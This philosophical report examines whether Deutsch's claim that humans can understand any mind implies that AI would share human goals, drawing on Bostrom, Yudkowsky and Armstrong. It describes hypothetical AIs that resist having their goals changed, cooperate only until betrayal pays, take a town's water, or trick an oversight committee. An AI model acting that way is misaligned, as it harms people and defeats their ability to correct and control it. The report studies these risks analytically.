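# Why comprehensible reasoning does not imply shared goals

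## What is the difference between understanding a mind and sharing its goals?

David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist who founded the quantum theory of computation, holds that humans can understand anything that any intelligence can understand, given enough time and memory. According to this claim, the universality thesis, a patient enough human could follow the thinking of even a superintelligence, a mind that far outperforms humans in nearly every intellectual task.

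The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have written since the early 2000s about what such a mind would want. They argue that a machine could reason superbly in pursuit of something no human being cares about, and that people could die because they were in the way. Understanding a mind does not guarantee agreement with it, since a person can understand exactly what someone else is doing and want no part of it. Some people who accept the universality thesis still take it as an answer to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. They naturally expect minds that understand each other to come to terms, but that conclusion needs further argument.

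### The exchange between Harris and Deutsch

Deutsch accepted this distinction when Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and writer, put it to him in an interview. *Surviving the Cosmos* (Harris, 2016) is the transcript of that December 2015 podcast episode, in which the two discussed AI. Harris worried that a self-improving machine would become to humans what humans are to chickens, and that we would be unable to understand its thinking. Deutsch replied that the comparison was wrong because there is only one kind of computation, so brains and machines can differ only in speed, memory and knowledge, and people can add to all of these.

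Even if Deutsch is right, a chicken that somehow learned to follow the farmer's reasoning would understand why its feed had improved, but the farmer would still want to eat it. Harris then raised this problem by asking Deutsch to imagine a machine that finds a better use for the atoms in your body than you do. He used the standard example, the paperclip maximiser.

Bostrom (2003) gave an early example in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in which well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing a superintelligence's goal system and leave it with making paperclips as its top goal. It plans and invents far better than they do, so it turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. It also resists any attempt to give it a better goal, because it would make fewer paperclips if its goal changed. Bostrom chose an arbitrary goal to illustrate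 that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives.

Harris granted that nobody would be stupid enough to build such a thing, but later asked whether we could build it if we were. Deutsch answered that human culture has error-correcting mechanisms to stop people doing that, but that they are imperfect and "there's no fundamental reason why that can't happen". Harris had evidently thought Deutsch was claiming more, so he asked whether some deep principle of computation or knowledge ruled it out. Deutsch said no, and added that people had done that sort of thing before.

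Harris concluded that he had been hearing "two very different claims". One is that computation can in principle bridge any gap in understanding between humans and a superintelligence. The other is that things will probably go well, given what smart people tend to do when they design machines, which Harris thought was a much weaker reason to feel reassured. Deutsch agreed that the claims differ. He said the claim about understanding concerns "what must be so", while a good outcome is possible "if we play our cards right". He thought civilisation could plausibly succeed or fail at this.

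Deutsch conceded less than a quick reading suggests. A few minutes earlier he had argued against the idea of a mind whose values all rest on making paperclips. Such a mind would need a foundational goal that nothing else in it could revise, and he thinks that moral ideas, like scientific ones, grow by correcting errors and have no foundation. So he may well believe that any paperclip maximiser people managed to build would lack real creativity, or that a creative one would not stay a paperclip maximiser for long, though this is unclear from the transcript. But his doubt rests on a theory of how moral ideas change, and someone could reject that theory while accepting everything he says about computation.

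Deutsch told Harris that humans are dangerous and that AIs are dangerous to the same extent. He compared AIs to wayward teenagers, and parents can usually follow a teenager's reasoning. He also expected the values of people 20,000 years from now to seem alien to us, even if nobody ever built an AI. In each comparison, the minds are of the same kind but their values still differ.

*Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, relies more heavily on universality. One of its objections to the AI-risk case is that a real AGI (an artificial general intelligence, able to reason across all domains as humans can) would be a person and a "universal explainer", Deutsch's term for a mind that can create and understand any explanation. That may be true, but it describes what the AGI could come to know and leaves open what it would try to do.

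### Final goals and instrumental goals

"Sharing a goal" is ambiguous because a goal can be final or instrumental. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it serves another goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses filing a tax return as an example of an instrumental goal. Hardly anyone has a drive to fill one out, but filing it averts trouble that would get in the way of nearly everything else a person wants.

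The important question is whether humans and a machine share final goals, because sharing instrumental goals doesn't prevent conflict. A paperclip maximiser's final goal is paperclips, and it wants steel, electricity, computing power and its own continued operation as means to that end. Humans also want steel and electricity, so they share some instrumental goals with the machine, but two parties who want the same steel for different purposes are competitors. Cooperation can be instrumental too. Bostrom describes a machine whose final goal is to calculate digits of pi and which behaves well as long as good behaviour gets it more digits. Once it expects more digits from destroying the human species, it stops cooperating, even though its final goal hasn't changed.

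A paperclip maximiser's reasoning could be quite ordinary. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky imagines an alien who credibly offers humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many paperclips. They would look for ore, design factories and worry about bottlenecks in the wire supply, much as the maximiser would. The humans would want the paperclips for the money, while the maximiser would want them for their own sake, but this would make very little difference to the engineering.

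### Three things that "understanding" can mean

The word "understand" has several meanings. A historian who says she understands why a general retreated means that she can reconstruct his reasons. A man who says he understands his dog mostly means that he knows what it will do when the doorbell rings. And a friend who has just quit her job and says "I knew you'd understand" is asking for sympathy, or at least assuming it.

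The historian is *following the reasons*. Given what an agent believes and wants, she can see why each step seemed a good one. The universality thesis is about this kind of understanding. There is even some reason to expect much of an AI's reasoning to look familiar, because it would be reasoning about the same world. If Anyone Builds It's *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online companion to a book on AI risk, describes a system trained to predict the next frame from a webcam pointed at the sky. Whatever the training method, a system that gets good at this task will predict a blue, grey or night-dark sky, never a plaid one. Footage of the real sky corrects bad predictions, but it would not correct a preference for plaid skies over blue ones.

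The dog owner is predicting acts, which Deutsch clearly distinguishes from understanding. He told Harris that creatures who create knowledge are profoundly unpredictable, while also talking about understanding them. These claims are consistent because predicting a discovery in full detail would require making it first, but anyone with enough patience can follow it once somebody has written it down. So even if the universality thesis proved entirely correct, people still could not say in advance what a superintelligence was going to do.

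The friend who quit her job hopes that her listener is *endorsing the aim*, which means wanting her goal for its own sake, as she does, or at least thinking it worth wanting. A listener can follow her reasons without endorsing her aim. They can reconstruct the whole decision, including the savings account, the awful manager and the plan to breed alpacas, and still think that breeding alpacas is a terrible idea.

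### Four combinations

Following an agent's reasoning is different from sharing its goals. An onlooker can do both, either one alone, or neither, and all four cases occur in everyday life.

| | Goals shared | Goals not shared |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning followed** | Two parents choose a school for their daughter and check each other's arguments. | A detective works out how a burglar planned the job, including why he waited for the family's holiday. |
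| **Reasoning not followed** | A patient takes a drug on the advice of a doctor whose medicine is beyond him. | A weak amateur plays chess against a world champion. |

The detective's case is the important one for the universality thesis. If the thesis is true, a paperclip maximiser is like the burglar. Investigators with unlimited time could reconstruct every step of its plan and find nothing wrong with the reasoning, but they would still want to stop it.

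In his conversation with Harris about expertise, Deutsch described the patient's case: when he consults a doctor, he assumes the recommendation came from largely the same process he would have adopted if he had been present at every stage. He has not followed that process, but he has a theory about the doctor and about how medicine corrects its errors, and he is ready to drop the theory if he sees signs that the correction has failed. People constantly rely on minds they cannot follow, and much of that reliance depends on the other party wanting the right thing.

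It is possible to know the result of a process without knowing the steps. Yudkowsky explained this in 2008 using the example of a chess game against Garry Kasparov, the former world champion. Yudkowsky, who describes himself as a very weak player, can guess that some openings are more likely than others and that Kasparov will not walk into an obvious checkmate, but he can predict little else about Kasparov's moves. If he could predict each move exactly, he could play those moves himself and would be at least as good as Kasparov. Yet he can predict with great confidence that Kasparov will win.

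That confidence comes from knowing what Kasparov is trying to achieve on the board and how good he is at achieving it. Yudkowsky uses an imaginary machine to show what this knowledge contributes. Suppose that in every position he writes down his probabilities for Kasparov's next move, and a computer then picks a move at random according to those probabilities. His forecast for each move is the same for the computer as for Kasparov. But he would easily beat the computer, because it would occasionally play a terrible move by chance. He is pleased when the computer surprises him but worried when Kasparov does, because Kasparov has probably seen something he missed. Yudkowsky is equally uncertain about their moves but expects opposite results, because Kasparov is choosing moves to win and the computer is not pursuing any goal.

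Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent "cognitively uncontainable" in a domain when we cannot hold all its possible strategies in our own minds. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice within the game, though the novice can be sure that it will not physically knock over the board. Bostrom similarly argues that observers might predict some of a superintelligence's goals without being able to predict its particular actions.

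The chess example makes forecasting look easier than it would be with an artificial mind, because the rules of chess define Kasparov's goal. Somebody would have to find out what an artificial mind wanted. Being able to follow its reasoning might help a great deal with that, but it would not change what the mind wanted. Kasparov could explain every move to the amateur after the game, including the queen sacrifice that looked like a blunder, until the amateur understood them all, but he would still have been trying to win.

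### The missing premise

Written out, the argument from universality to shared goals has a hole in it:

1. Humans can understand anything that any intelligence can understand.
2. …
3. Therefore an artificial intelligence will share our goals.

The paperclip maximiser shows that line 3 does not follow from line 1 alone. We can describe, without contradiction, a machine whose every thought a patient human could follow and whose final goal is to make paperclips. A consistent description is not evidence that such a machine is likely, and someone may have good grounds for thinking it impossible. But those grounds would have to be added at line 2 as a linking premise, which is a further claim that, together with the universality thesis, would yield the conclusion.

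Deutsch told Harris that an AI's morality would begin as ours, since we have no other culture to give it, and would then change by improvement. He also said that while AIs were only a few years of thinking ahead of us, we could adopt their ideas where these were better than ours and persuade them where they were not. Understanding an AI would help us persuade it, since it is hard to argue with someone whose reasons you cannot follow. But to persuade it to want something different, we would also need a standard of "better" that both sides accept. A paperclip maximiser could follow the case for human life perfectly and still judge that case by how many paperclips acting on it would produce.

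Philosophers have offered other premises that might link comprehension to shared goals. One is that there are moral truths that any good enough reasoner would discover and act on. Another is that nobody could interpret a mind without finding that it shares many of our values, in which case understanding a mind would always involve some agreement with it. Both are substantial claims that go beyond the universality thesis, and either might be false even if Deutsch is right about what humans can understand.

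## What does the universality thesis say humans could understand?

Deutsch bases the universality thesis on a result about computers, that one machine can do the work of all the others. He then argues that human minds have a similar reach over explanations. The result about computers is very secure, but the claim about minds is much easier to doubt, and Deutsch does not say he has proved it.

### One machine that can run any program

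In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, following a fixed table of rules. Depending on its table, a machine might add numbers or sort names. Turing showed that a single universal machine could do the work of any other such machine if it had the other machine's rules on its tape along with the data. It would read those rules and carry them out. Ordinary computers work similarly, so the same laptop can run a spreadsheet or a chess program.

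Turing could show fairly easily that his machine covered every known algorithm (a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem). He also needed to argue that it covered every algorithm anyone might discover later, but for that he had only informal arguments, which he described as "fundamentally, appeals to intuition" (Quanta Magazine, 2015).

In 1985 Deutsch grounded the claim in physics. Computers are physical objects, so the laws of physics determine what they can compute. In *The Deutsch Files III*, a 2024 interview with the podcast host Naval, he summarized his result as showing that if quantum theory is true, then Turing's conjecture is true in physics. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he explained to Joseph Walker that a laptop is a very good approximation to a universal Turing machine, limited only by its finite memory and the fact that it will eventually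 break. A universal Turing machine can compute the same classical functions as a universal quantum computer, which can perform any computation that any physical object can perform.

A brain is a physical object, so a big enough computer could compute anything a brain can. Deutsch thinks a person can also compute anything a computer can, because someone with a pencil and enough paper and time could carry out any program by hand.

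Being able to run any program does not make every question answerable. No Turing machine can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop, and according to *Mathematical Explanation in Computer Science* even unlimited time and space would not help. But a superintelligence would face the same limit, so the limit gives it no advantage over us.

### Why Deutsch thinks there can be no superhuman minds

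Deutsch applied the argument to people in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). The astronomer Martin Rees had speculated that some aspects of reality might be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replied that if our brains lack speed or memory, we can add more, as people have done since they started writing things down. He told Harris that if an alien's theory took up a terabyte and a human brain held only 100 gigabytes, we could in principle enlarge the brain. If our brains lack something that no amount of speed or memory could supply, Deutsch thinks Rees's claim amounts to saying that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch regards as belief in the supernatural.

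If the aliens had a special organ for forming concepts that we cannot, an artificial device could in principle do the same job for us. Deutsch discussed this idea with Dwarkesh Patel in *David Deutsch*, an episode of Patel's podcast, using the example of a part of the brain that people need in order to feel love. Any such part affects the rest of the brain only by passing electrical signals and changing the concentrations of chemicals. A device could compute which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust, so surgeons could in principle fit one to a person born without that part.

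Under the universality thesis, minds can differ only in knowledge, speed and memory, so Deutsch concludes that "there can be no such thing as a superhuman mind as such". He expects machines to speed up human thinking, give it more working memory and take over the drudgery. But he says artificial scientists and philosophers will never use a concept that humans are inherently incapable of understanding.

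The argument about hardware looks sound if brains are just computers, but the argument about the supernatural is weaker. Chimpanzees can't understand quantum theory, and nobody thinks this makes it supernatural. Similarly, some truth could have a good explanation that aliens understand and humans can't. Deutsch would answer that humans, unlike chimpanzees, have crossed a threshold beyond which they can understand any explanation. But Rees doubts this claim, so Deutsch can't use it as a premise against him.

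The philosopher Colin McGinn and the linguist Noam Chomsky have also argued that humans may never be able to understand some truths. Harris supported this view by arguing that evolution did not tune our intuitions to the very small, the very large or the very fast, so our success in understanding them may be a lucky accident that won't lead to full understanding.

### Does running a program amount to understanding it?

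Deutsch pointed out to Walker that his washing machine contains a universal computer, because general-purpose chips became cheaper than custom circuits. The washing machine doesn't explain anything, so universal hardware can't be enough to make a universal explainer. Deutsch agrees, since he thinks a universal machine mainly lacks knowledge. He guesses that a chimpanzee's brain could run a human mind if someone could install it by altering the neurons. On this account, the difference between a chimpanzee and a physicist is mostly software. Turing's result is about hardware, so Deutsch also needs a claim about human software.

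People argued over this step in a thread on the forum LessWrong, *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*. One of them recalled that in kindergarten he knew enough arithmetic to have learned the symbol-shuffling rules of Boolean logic, so in a sense he could have done any computation. A child like that could carry out each operation of a proof correctly without knowing why, and if he forgot a step he couldn't work it out again.

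Another participant gave the example of the Ackermann function, whose rules fit on three lines but whose values quickly become too large to write out. He said he could probably compute one of these values with an infinite notebook and infinite time, but that this would have little to do with understanding the result.

The philosopher John Searle's Chinese room also came up in the thread. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Perhaps the room as a whole understands Chinese, but the man doesn't. Someone who traced a superintelligence's program with pencil and paper would be in his position. She would be serving as the machine's hardware, and however long she did it, she might never learn what the machine was thinking about.

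A defender of Deutsch replied that Deutsch had never equated computing with understanding. In the book, he deals with computing power first and then argues separately against the idea that we might be qualitatively unable to understand something. He would hardly need the second argument if the first had settled the matter. The critic accepted this but answered that it left no strong reason to believe that humans can explain everything. We also cannot check by looking for counterexamples, because nobody could find something that humans are unable to think of.

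The critic seems to be right about this. Once we separate explaining from computing, Turing's result shows only that our hardware is no obstacle. Deutsch still has his argument about the supernatural, and he also makes a good point about how human thought differs from biological evolution. He told Naval that evolution can move only in small steps, each of which must produce a living organism. An aeronautical engineer driving to work can wonder whether wings should be made of paper, see the flaw and drop the idea, without building a series of aeroplanes that crash. For Deutsch, being universal means that we can reach any idea and criticise it. This explains why human thought reaches so much further than evolution does, but it leaves open whether human thought can reach everything.

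In the same interview he said that nobody can prove anything about AGI without a theory of AGI, since "you can't prove something about something that you can't define". He doesn't consider this a weakness because he is a critical rationalist. Like the philosopher Karl Popper, he thinks knowledge grows by conjecture and criticism and never rests on secure foundations. By that standard explanatory universality is a respectable conjecture. But people who say that "computation is universal" as though this settled what humans can understand are treating that conjecture as a proven theorem.

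### Could every adult learn quantum computing?

Patel said that between 21 and 24 per cent of Americans fall into the lowest level of a national literacy survey, meaning they can't do things like find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether these people could explain quantum computing, and whether the theory of universal explainers fails if they can't.

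Deutsch answered that they could, with some conditions. A few people have brain damage so severe that someone would have to repair the hardware first, but he was certain that this couldn't account for 24 per cent of the population. The others lack the right software, and wanting it isn't enough to acquire it. Brett Hall, who has interviewed Deutsch alongside Naval, would like to speak Mandarin but never will, because he'll never want it enough to learn it. Yet some of Deutsch's relatives had to migrate to a very alien place and soon spoke languages they had never wanted to learn. Deutsch thinks learning quantum computing could require an even bigger change. A person who thinks in terms of pride and manliness rather than logic would have to absorb much of another culture before the subject made sense.

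Patel objected that the IQs of identical twins raised in different families have a correlation of about 0.8, roughly what you'd get by testing the same person on two different days. He thought a difference in hardware explained this much better. Deutsch replied that you can't tell the cause from a correlation. He said IQ might depend on how well adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half, in some respect nobody has thought to measure, and adults might treat identical twins alike in that respect even in different homes.

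That is possible but very hard to test, because Deutsch leaves open what the crucial treatment is. He sounds more confident that these differences are software than his evidence allows. But the universality thesis doesn't depend on that claim. If genes made some people slower learners with less working memory, they would still differ from quick learners only in speed and memory, and the thesis is about what a person could understand with unlimited amounts of both. To refute it, you would need a healthy adult who had endless time, help and motivation and still never understood quantum computing, and nobody can run that experiment.

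But this defence makes the thesis less useful in practice, because by Deutsch's own account people can be capable of understanding something and still fail to understand it for a very long time. Harris asked him to imagine a world of seven billion people, none of whom could begin to understand what Turing was up to. Deutsch replied that something like this had happened for almost the whole of human existence. He put our species' age at between 50,000 and 200,000 years, and said that for nearly all that time people had the capacity to do everything we do now but lived in cultures that kept them from using it.

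### Equal "in every important sense"

Deutsch ended his passage on superhuman minds by saying that humans and AIs will never be other than equal "in every important sense". The mathematician Olle Häggström disputed this in his book *Here Be Dragons* (2016), in a passage that a reader quoted in the comments on Häggström's blog post *Scott Aaronson on AI safety* (2022). Häggström argued that even if Deutsch is right about the reach of human intelligence, people have many shortcomings now, so robots might still exterminate them. He said the difference in military power would surely be an important inequality. In the comments, he added that if being a universal explainer made him safe from robots, it would also make it impossible for him to lose at chess to Magnus Carlsen.

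The reader fairly objected that Deutsch had never said universality makes extinction impossible. Deutsch told Harris that AIs are as dangerous as humans are, so the chess comparison doesn't refute his position. But the original objection does count against the phrase "every important sense", because two sides can be equal in what they could eventually understand while one is far better at winning wars.

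The same reader quoted another admirer of Deutsch, who estimated that an AGI with a processor a thousand times as powerful as a human brain would be very roughly as good as a thousand people working on the same problem. He meant the estimate to make superintelligence sound less alarming. But a person with a thousand capable opponents is in serious trouble, even if he could understand all their plans given a few centuries.

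Universality also does not imply efficiency. A universal machine can imitate any other, but it may need many steps for each step of the machine it is imitating. The psychologist Steven Pinker, the other guest in Walker's dialogue, said you'd be ill-advised to play video games on the chip from your washing machine. Deutsch agreed that games may always need specialised hardware, though he thought it might be convenient to keep the underlying computation general.

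A human would take impractically long to imitate a computer. If a woman traced a program by hand at one step per second and never slept, she would need about 32 years to get through what a chip running a billion steps per second does in one second, and about 1,900 years to get through what it does in a minute. Deutsch would reasonably reply that she could use a computer to do the tracing at full speed, but she would still have to understand what it had done.

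His long-term answer is to improve her brain with implants. Patel doubted that we could increase the speed and memory of human brains so easily, and Harris worried that fast AIs might arrive before the implants. The LessWrong writer who had recalled his kindergarten days accepted that if someone slowly merged better hardware into his brain, his future self might come to understand anything. But he didn't think that future self could explain it all to him as he is now, any more than he could explain to his kindergarten self what group theory implies for semiconductor physics. If he's right, some of the humans who "could understand anything" would be very different from any human alive today.

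### Understanding any goal

All these disputes involve the difference between understanding in principle and understanding in practice. Something is comprehensible in principle if a human with unlimited time, memory and patience could understand it, and in practice if actual people could understand it soon enough to act on what they learn. A plan that takes 1,900 years to understand could be comprehensible in principle, but certainly not in practice.

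From here on, this report assumes that Deutsch is right about comprehension in principle. On this assumption, a human with unlimited time, memory and patience could properly understand any thought that any intelligence could have, and not merely trace the computation. The assumption is generous because it sets aside the doubts about human software and closed truths. The report does not assume that humans could do this in practice.

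The universality thesis covers goals as well as theories. If a machine has a goal, something in its workings favours some outcomes over others. That is information, so a human could study it and learn which outcomes the machine favours and how its plans are supposed to bring them about. A paperclip maximiser's goal fits in one sentence. Another machine's goal might take a library of books to describe, but a human with unlimited patience could read and understand them all.

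A universal computer can run any program you give it, so you can't infer which program a machine is running from the fact that it is universal. Likewise, you can't infer which goal a mind has from the fact that it can understand every goal.

Deutsch's passage on superhuman minds includes one prediction about what AIs will want. He wrote that super-fast AIs will never search the internet by reading billions of documents creatively for meaning, because they won't want to do such tasks any more than humans do. He may be right, but this prediction does not follow from universality.

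## Do the orthogonality and mind-design-space arguments assume that AI would be incomprehensible?

In his conversation with Deutsch, Harris worried both that people would be unable to understand a superintelligent machine and that it might want something terrible. The universality thesis would answer both worries if a machine could have terrible goals only when people couldn't understand its thinking. But the main arguments that an AI could have almost any goal, which Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Bostrom's Oxford colleague Stuart Armstrong published between 2008 and 2013, contain no premise about what humans can understand.

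### Bostrom on intelligence and goals

Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis in 2012, in the paper that contains his tax-return example. The thesis is that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. He claims that there is a possible agent at nearly every point.

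His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Intelligence is skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.
2. An agent can use this skill to look for the best way of achieving any goal.
3. Becoming more intelligent need not give an agent beliefs that would make it drop its goal.
4. So an agent of nearly any intelligence could have nearly any final goal.

Line 1 is a choice about how to use the word "intelligence". Some philosophers would require more of a rational agent. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference was irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be brilliant at arranging for his pains to fall on Tuesdays, and Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean this kind of skill.

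Line 3 is easier to dispute. The philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, because action also requires a desire. If Hume was right, an agent could learn any number of facts and still want what it wanted before. Bostrom says his argument doesn't depend on Hume's view, since an agent's existing desire might be strong enough to override anything its new beliefs moved it to do, or a very intelligent agent might never acquire beliefs that motivate action.

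He adds that an agent might be superb at planning but lack a faculty it needs to fully understand moral facts. The universality thesis weakens this defence, because if every AGI is a universal explainer, it could understand moral facts too. But this would matter only if understanding a moral fact were enough to make an agent act on it, which is a claim about morality and motivation.

Bostrom brings up the limits of human understanding only when he discusses prediction. He says a superintelligence might be "in certain respects opaque to human analysis", but argues that we could still predict a good deal about it. We might know what goal its designers gave it, which human brain they copied, or which instrumental goals would be useful to almost any agent. He therefore treats opacity as an obstacle to prediction, and if Deutsch could show that a superintelligence would not be opaque, that would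 not weaken the orthogonality thesis.

### Armstrong on what a sceptic must deny

Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis. He concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally, because an agent that wants to be much less efficient won't stay intelligent for long, and an agent whose goal takes five planets' worth of material to describe could hardly function. He excludes such goals and argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal.

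Armstrong argues that anyone who thinks no efficient agent could have a particular goal G must also believe that a human society with a million years, huge resources and every reason to design such an agent would fail. They must also believe that a society of people highly motivated to achieve G could not achieve it, which he thinks contradicts everything we know about human nature.

The point about a motivated society depends on a loose definition of a goal. For Armstrong, an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. A town that makes paperclips because someone has threatened to destroy it would fit this definition, but its people only want to survive. Someone who thinks wanting paperclips for their own sake is special will not accept the town as an example.

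Armstrong partly answers this. If someone held a gun to your head, you would work hard at almost anything, and the gun would not make you less intelligent. He suggests building both roles into one machine, where a simple routine measures progress towards a goal G and punishes the rest of the program when progress is poor. The machine as a whole would then pursue G.

For superintelligent machines, he uses the idea of an oracle, an AI that accurately answers questions about the world. Engineers could connect an oracle to a less intelligent machine with goal G. The machine would query the oracle about the outcome of each of its options and pick the best one for G. Together they would form a superintelligence with goal G. Anyone who thinks this is impossible has to explain why having a particular goal would prevent a machine from getting accurate predictions.

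Human understanding plays a small part in Armstrong's paper, and it supports his argument. He is most confident about goals that people can understand, concluding that we could almost certainly build a human-level AI with any "human-comprehensible goal". He also imagines a committee of human-level AIs that checks a superintelligence's actions and keeps it working towards the goal G, but admits that this would fail if the superintelligence could trick any committee. A committee that could understand the superintelligence in practice would be harder to trick, which would make Armstrong's argument stronger.

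### Yudkowsky's map of possible minds

Yudkowsky started from how varied minds could be. His *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008) maps mind design space, the set of all possible minds. All of humanity fits into a tiny dot on this map. A region of smarter minds that we would still recognise as people surrounds the dot, followed by a wider region of minds that those people might grow into, and then everything else. He writes that two AI designs could have less in common than a person has with a petunia.

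Bostrom makes the same point by comparing the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem vastly different to us, but if you saw their brains side by side, you might not be able to tell which was whose.

Yudkowsky then considers only minds whose design fits into a trillion bits. There are about two to the power of a trillion ways to fill in those bits, so a claim that all minds do something has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one mind does it has that many chances to be true. He repeated the count a day later in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* to suggest that for any argument, there is a possible mind that it would not persuade.

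He assumes that a mind is a physical system with a design, that a great many designs are possible, and that minds with different designs can behave differently. Deutsch has no reason to object to this, since he also thinks minds are programs. In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) likewise starts by equating all minds with software, then argues that there are infinitely many of them.

Deutsch's claim that humans could understand every mind may conflict with the mind-design-space argument, since by Yudkowsky's reckoning a claim about all minds has an enormous number of chances to be false. But that number doesn't prove the claim false. Of all possible programs, for instance, none can solve the halting problem, which would require always being able to tell whether a program will stop. Yudkowsky says only that the space contains minds with almost any logically consistent property. If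 Deutsch is right, the space contains no incomprehensible minds, but it still contains the paperclip maximiser, because a patient human could follow both its goal and its plans.

### A choice that anyone could check

The standard mathematical picture of a rational agent makes it easy to see how two agents could reason equally well and want different things. The agent follows this rule:

Choose the act *a* with the highest sum, over all outcomes *s*, of P(*s* given *a*) × U(*s*).

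P(*s* given *a*) is the probability that outcome *s* will happen if the agent does *a*. U(*s*), the agent's utility function, is a number for how much the agent values that outcome. The agent works out the sum for each act open to it and picks the act with the highest.

If an engineer replaces U with a different utility function, P stays the same, because the probabilities depend on how the world works. The search also stays the same, because it is only a method for finding the highest total. The original and modified agents might learn about different things, since each would look into whatever affected its own goal, but either could learn anything the other knew. Armstrong says the orthogonality thesis would be trivially true for an AI built this way.

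A hypothetical agent has to choose between two plans for a paperclip factory. Plan 1 has a 0.9 chance of making 1,000 paperclips but is certain to leave a nearby town without water. Plan 2 has a 0.9 chance of making 100 paperclips and is certain to leave the town's water supply intact. If either plan fails, it produces no paperclips. One version of the agent values only paperclips, at one point each. Another version also values the town's water, at 5,000 points.

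| Plan | Outcome | Probability | Value if only clips count | Value if the water counts too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 clips, no water | 0.9 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | No clips, no water | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 clips, water spared | 0.9 | 100 | 5,100 |
| 2 | No clips, water spared | 0.1 | 0 | 5,000 |

The agent that values only paperclips scores plan 1 at 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 and plan 2 at 0.9 × 100 = 90, so it chooses plan 1. The agent that also values the water scores plan 1 at 900 too, but it scores plan 2 at 0.9 × 5,100 + 0.1 × 5,000 = 5,090, so it chooses plan 2.

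Anyone in the town could check both calculations by hand and find no mistake, but one of the agents would still take their water. They might be able to change its mind by correcting a factual error. For example, if they showed that plan 1 had only a 0.05 chance of working, its score would fall to 50 and the agent would switch to plan 2. But telling the agent that people need water would make no difference, because it already knows that and its utility function gives the water no points.

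Even an agent that cared about the water might take it. If the agent valued the water at 800 points, plan 2 would score 890, still less than plan 1's 900.

Many minds don't have a separate utility function for an engineer to replace. Armstrong points out that humans don't, and neither do neural networks, the kind of system behind today's leading AI models. Yudkowsky adds that some designs can have only certain goals. AIXI-tl, for example, is a theoretical agent that can care only about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, so it would be hard to make it want diamonds. The two plans still show that careful, transparent reasoning can serve very different goals, since a single kind of agent is enough to establish that, but they don't show how any actual AI works.

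### Putting the two claims together

Bostrom, Armstrong and Yudkowsky don't discuss the universality thesis in these works, but we can reconstruct an argument that combines it with theirs:

1. Every general intelligence is comprehensible in principle.
2. General intelligences can have almost any final goal.
3. So minds that are comprehensible in principle can have almost any final goal.

This argument has the same valid form as "Every novel has an ending, and novels can be about almost anything, so books with endings can be about almost anything." Line 1 follows from the universality thesis, and line 2 is the orthogonality thesis applied to AGI. Someone who accepts line 1 can still reject line 2, but they need a reason other than line 1.

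Deutsch's supporters also argue that a creative mind would criticise the goal of making paperclips and eventually give it up. Perhaps it would, but that is a claim about how minds change their goals, and whether it is true doesn't depend on whether we could understand such a mind.

After arguing with some of Deutsch's supporters on Twitter, Eli Tyre replied to them in *First Response to the Crit Rats about AI Risk* ("crit rats" are critical rationalists). He agrees with them that humans and AGIs can in principle represent any computable idea, given enough space, that an AGI's goals would be ideas like any others, and that those goals would change over time. He also thinks it would be abhorrent to lock his own current values into an AGI, but he expects AGI to lead to human extinction by default.

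Many of Tyre's opponents believe that computation is universal but that a paperclip maximiser is impossible, and he also can't see how they reconcile these beliefs. The maximiser seems to him a possible mind, "however improbable it is", and he asks why a Turing machine couldn't represent it.

This is a good question, but it doesn't settle the matter. A universal computer can run any program that exists, but some programs can't exist, such as one that solves the halting problem. A program that scores plans by how many paperclips they would produce is easy to write, but much harder to make good at physics and engineering. Tyre's opponents could say that nobody can do that without also making the program free to change its goal. They would then need to explain why a creative program can't have a lasting desire for paperclips, which the universality of computation doesn't explain.

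### Possible, no harder to build, or likely

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for claims of different strength. The weakest claim is that intelligent agents with almost any goal are possible. A stronger claim is that an agent with a strange goal would be no harder to build than an agent with a familiar one. The strongest is that the AIs people actually build are likely to have goals that conflict with ours.

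Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the orthogonality thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that some possible agent wants to make paperclips, since making them is a manageable problem. The strong form is that this agent need not be twisted, complicated or inefficient, because its thinking need not be any harder than working out how to make paperclips. To show what would make the strong form false, he compares a superintelligence that wants paperclips for their own sake with one that makes them for pay. If the first could keep its goal only by failing to notice how pointless paperclips are, it might plan worse than the second.

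Yudkowsky supports the strong form by pointing to mathematical descriptions of agents that work with any utility function, including some that can rewrite their own code and keep the same goal. These agents are far from practical. As of early 2017, the computing time of the most advanced ones grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements they reasoned about. Yudkowsky replies that nobody has given a reason why we could make such agents efficient if they wanted to protect sapient life but not if they wanted paperclips. This reply puts the burden of proof on his critics, but it is weaker support than an efficient example would be.

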